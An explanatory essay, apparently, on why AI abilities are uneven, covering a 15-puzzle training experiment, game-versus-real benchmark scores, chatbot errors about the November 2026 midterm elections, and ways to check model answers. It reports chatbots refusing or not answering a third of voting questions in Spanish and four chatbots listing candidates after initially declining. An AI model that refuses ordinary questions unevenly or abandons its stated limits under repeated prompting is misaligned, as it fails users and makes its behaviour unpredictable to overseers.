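Mitchell's example is a school problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The size of the fruit doesn't affect the total, which is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. A model that subtracts the five small kiwis gets 185. Researchers at Apple found that all the models they tested did substantially worse when problems contained irrelevant remarks like this one.

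Exams have the same limitation. Passing a bar exam is evidence of a person's other skills partly because nobody has memorised a large share of the internet. That assumption fails for a language model, so its pass may not predict the same skills.

Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, built a small model in which one can see why its abilities are uneven. The 15 puzzle is a four-by-four tray with 15 numbered tiles and one empty space, and the player slides the tiles until they are in order. Bhatia wrote each puzzle and its solution as a sequence of symbols, with 16 for the starting board, one for each tile moved, and a full stop when the board was solved. A program solved a million random boards, and Bhatia trained a GPT-type network from scratch to predict the next symbol in those solutions.

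The network then solved 99.9% of random boards it had not seen. In 2,996 of 3,000 tests, it made exactly the moves the teaching program would have made. It could not have memorised the answers, because there are more than ten trillion possible boards. But it failed on this one:

```
 1   2   3   4
 5   6   7   8
 9  10  11  12
13  14   _  15
```

The correct continuation is a 15, which slides that tile left, followed by a full stop. The network instead made a few other moves and then tried to move a tile that was stuck. It also failed when the board was already solved and it only had to stop. In both cases it gave its early mistakes a probability of more than 97%, so a user could not have spotted them from its confidence.

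Random boards are nearly always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training boards would probably include none. Every training solution passed through a nearly finished board, and the network had learned to make the last move from there. But it had seen such boards only after a long run of earlier moves, and practically never as a starting position. A person would regard the puzzle as the same in both situations, but for the network, starting from a nearly finished board was out of distribution.

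Bhatia notes that people fail in the opposite way, since they master the easy boards first. The experiment doesn't show how often this failure occurs in frontier models, which are vastly larger, have trained on far more varied material, and can work through a problem before answering. A developer could probably also fix the small network by adding some easy boards to its training. The experiment is still strong evidence that how easy a task looks to a person can be a bad guide to how easy it is for a model.

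### Whether game scores predict practical performance

If abilities are this uneven, a high score in a game might not predict how well a model does other work. In October, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this for questions about images in *Game2Real-Bench*. They wrote programs to generate 1,000 questions from 18 kinds of toy game, such as counting stacked blocks, following a cube as it rolls, and the board game Mancala. They then collected 400 questions about real photographs and videos that seemed to need the same four abilities: noticing fine detail, spatial reasoning, combining constraints and planning a sequence of steps. One of these tasks used assembly instructions for IKEA furniture and videos of people following them.

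Across 25 models, the two sets of scores were strongly correlated, at 0.935, where 1 would mean that one score predicted the other exactly. The models also ranked in much the same order on both. But they ranged from tiny open models that got about one question in eight right to GPT-5.6 Sol at 69.8%. With a spread that wide, the same models would probably do well on almost any two tests of visual reasoning.

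The agreement is much weaker among the strongest models, which is where a user is more likely to be choosing. The published scores for each ability work out to these totals:

| Model | Toy games | Photographs and video |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55% | 50% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50% | 58% |

GPT-5.6 Sol led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 15 points in the games but had no lead on the real images. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, scored lower than Claude Opus 4.8 in the games but higher on the images. With 400 questions, a two-point gap is probably noise, but an eight-point gap is more likely to be real.

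Liu, Feng and colleagues also gave four open models a solved game as an example before each real question. The average score rose by 4.9 points on constraints and fell by the same amount on fine detail, and overall accuracy fell slightly. The test used a single example in the prompt, so it does not show what training on games would do. The researchers also caution that similar scores don't prove that a model reasons the same way in both settings.

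In this benchmark, "real-world" means that each question is about a real picture and has a known answer. Practical work involves more than that, and in the robot tests, scores on spatial questions were a poor guide to how well a model could plan and act. Mitchell argues more broadly in The Yale Review that benchmark results rarely predict what a system can do in the real world. One reason is that models can be right for the wrong reasons. For example, a network that classified skin lesions very accurately relied partly on whether the photograph included a ruler, because doctors measured malignant lesions more often.

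Mitchell also points out that a job is more than a collection of tasks. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that AI would do better than radiologists within five years and said people should stop training them. Ten years later there was a shortage of radiologists. This is fair evidence against using test scores to predict what will happen to a whole profession. It is weaker evidence against using them to predict how a model will handle a single request, such as reading one table, because a request is much more like a test item than a job is.

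ARC Prize has a similar reservation about its own small, closed games. According to an October 2026 EconoTimes report on Astra's two scores, OpenAI gave no result for the model on GDPval, its test of economically valuable work, so we can't tell from the game score how well the model does such work. When GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported users' complaints about failures, though such complaints don't show how common the failures were.

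A very low game score is a reasonable warning about a model, especially for work with unfamiliar rules. A very high score is a reason to try the model on the actual job.

### Unfamiliar tasks and out-of-date facts

Some everyday requests resemble the tests in this field. A family that asks a model about a board game with a house rule is giving it the same kind of task that Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 with swapped chess pieces, and the model may fall back on the usual rule. It could make the same mistake with a form whose columns are in an unexpected order. With a floor plan, it may also make spatial errors, such as misreading the drawing or confusing the left of the page with the left of someone walking through the door.

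Better models make fewer errors on unfamiliar problems. But many wrong answers in ordinary use have nothing to do with unfamiliarity, and a model could solve every puzzle used in this research and still make those mistakes.

The American midterm elections of November 2026 provide a well-documented example. Shortly before the vote, NPR reported on a study by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). According to the study's announcement, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026), the researchers put common questions from Google's search suggestions to seven chatbots and AI search tools. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline,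 go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

These questions took a familiar form, such as asking for a voter registration deadline. States United's *AI and Elections* explains that they are difficult because the answer depends on the state, and sometimes on the county or precinct, and can change at every election. A model can't work out Michigan's current deadline by reasoning, so it has to find it in a source that is correct, current and about the right place.

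*We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a Washington Post test in which six chatbots wrote more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every US county. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist. Many errors came from websites that were wrong and seemed to have been written with the help of AI, so a model would mislead the voter even if it summarised such a page perfectly.

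Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. On voting questions, Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Claude models were among the best at ARC-AGI-3 that autumn, so performance on those games evidently did not predict accuracy here. The comparison is loose because the voting figures are reported by product, not by the model behind each answer. Anthropic also said that some of Claude's safeguards might have been inactive because part of the study used the company's developer interface. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), the nonprofit replied that its comparison had found similar answers on the website.

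In the same study, 32% of voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Someone who had tested a chatbot only in English would have had no reason to expect the higher rate in Spanish.

Models can also be inconsistent about what they refuse to do, so a single refusal is as weak a guide to later behaviour as a single correct answer. In NPR's own small test, five chatbots all declined at first to recommend candidates, but four of them listed candidates to consider after two or three prompts, including one saying that the user was in a hurry.

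### An answer that is cheap to check

How much any of this matters depends on whether the user can find the error. Suppose someone is running a tournament for six players over five rounds. Everyone must play everyone else once, and the organiser adds a house rule that Ana and Ben, who are brother and sister, must meet in the last round. A chatbot returns this made-up schedule:

| Round | Match 1 | Match 2 | Match 3 |
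|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana–Fay | Ben–Eli | Cal–Dee |
| 2 | Ana–Eli | Dee–Fay | Ben–Cal |
| 3 | Ana–Dee | Cal–Eli | Ben–Fay |
| 4 | Ana–Cal | Ben–Dee | Eli–Fay |
| 5 | Ana–Ben | Cal–Dee | Eli–Fay |

In this schedule, Cal and Dee play each other in rounds 1 and 5, and Eli and Fay in rounds 4 and 5. Cal never meets Fay, and Dee never meets Eli. The schedule still looks right because each player appears once in every round, and Ana and Ben meet at the end. Six players make 15 pairs, and ticking them off takes about a minute. Changing the last two matches of round 5 to Cal–Fay and Dee–Eli fixes the schedule.

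The organiser didn't need to know which model wrote the schedule or whether it understood tournaments, because a schedule that passes the check is correct even if a weak model found it by luck. Many practical tasks also have answers that are harder to find than to check, such as a route that has to connect, a spreadsheet formula with a known total, or a program that must pass a set of tests. For these tasks, it can make sense to use a model that is wrong fairly often, as long as the user checks its answers.

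### An answer that is expensive to check

Suppose a homeowner uploads a floor plan and asks whether they can safely remove the wall between the kitchen and the living room. The model replies that the wall is not load-bearing and gives four plausible reasons. The plan shows where the walls are, but it may not show what rests on them. The homeowner can't test the answer without removing the wall, which could damage the house if the answer is wrong.

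Asking for more explanation does not help much, because the homeowner cannot judge the explanation either. The model's record on other questions is also of little help. To be 95% confident that a model is wrong less than 1% of the time, a person would need to see it answer about 300 similar questions in a row without a mistake, and no homeowner has that many similar walls to ask about.

A rough calculation shows when to pay for a check. It is worth the money if:

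chance of error × cost of an error > cost of the check

If an engineer's visit costs $500 and removing the wrong wall would cost $50,000, the visit is worth paying for if the model's chance of error exceeds 1%. The homeowner can't know that the chance is lower than that. The model can still be useful before the visit, for example by explaining what the engineer will look for or listing questions to ask.

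The voter's deadline falls between these cases. An election office can confirm it in a minute or two, but the voter can't tell from the answer that it needs checking. One chatbot in the election study gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. A voter who trusted them might not have discovered the error until after the real deadline had passed.

### Questions to ask before relying on an answer

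A user can start by judging how unusual the task is, which is different from how hard it feels. A difficult question from a standard textbook may be more familiar to a model than an easy one with a twist. If the task has an unusual rule, it helps to try the model first on a small case that uses the same rule and that the user has already solved by hand. The case should be close to the real task, because success under the usual rule is weak evidence of success under a changed one.

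For a plain question of fact, it is more useful to ask whether the answer changes with time or place, as deadlines, prices, opening hours and local regulations do. If it does, the user should open the linked page and check who published it and when. The best source is preferably the office that sets the rule. Agreement between two websites is weak confirmation if both may have copied the same error, or if a language model wrote them.

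Performance also depends on the model and its settings. In *Game2Real-Bench*, Liu, Feng and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 69.8% when it could think before answering and 28.3% when it could not, which is lower than the score of an open model with only 4 billion parameters. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra's score depended heavily on whether the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning. A headline about what AI can do therefore describes one model in one set-up, and someone using a cheaper model, or the same model in a faster mode, may get much worse results. Likewise, a bad experience with last year's model or a quick mode is a poor reason to dismiss a better one.

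The most useful question is whether the user can check a result without relying on the model that produced it. Asking the same model to look again is a weak test because it may change a right answer to a wrong one, as the small Qwen model did when it rechecked spatial questions. Running a program, adding up a column of figures or phoning an office to confirm a detail is a far better test. Small errors compound over a long task, so checking the work at several points is safer than waiting until the end, when an early mistake may have affected everything after it.
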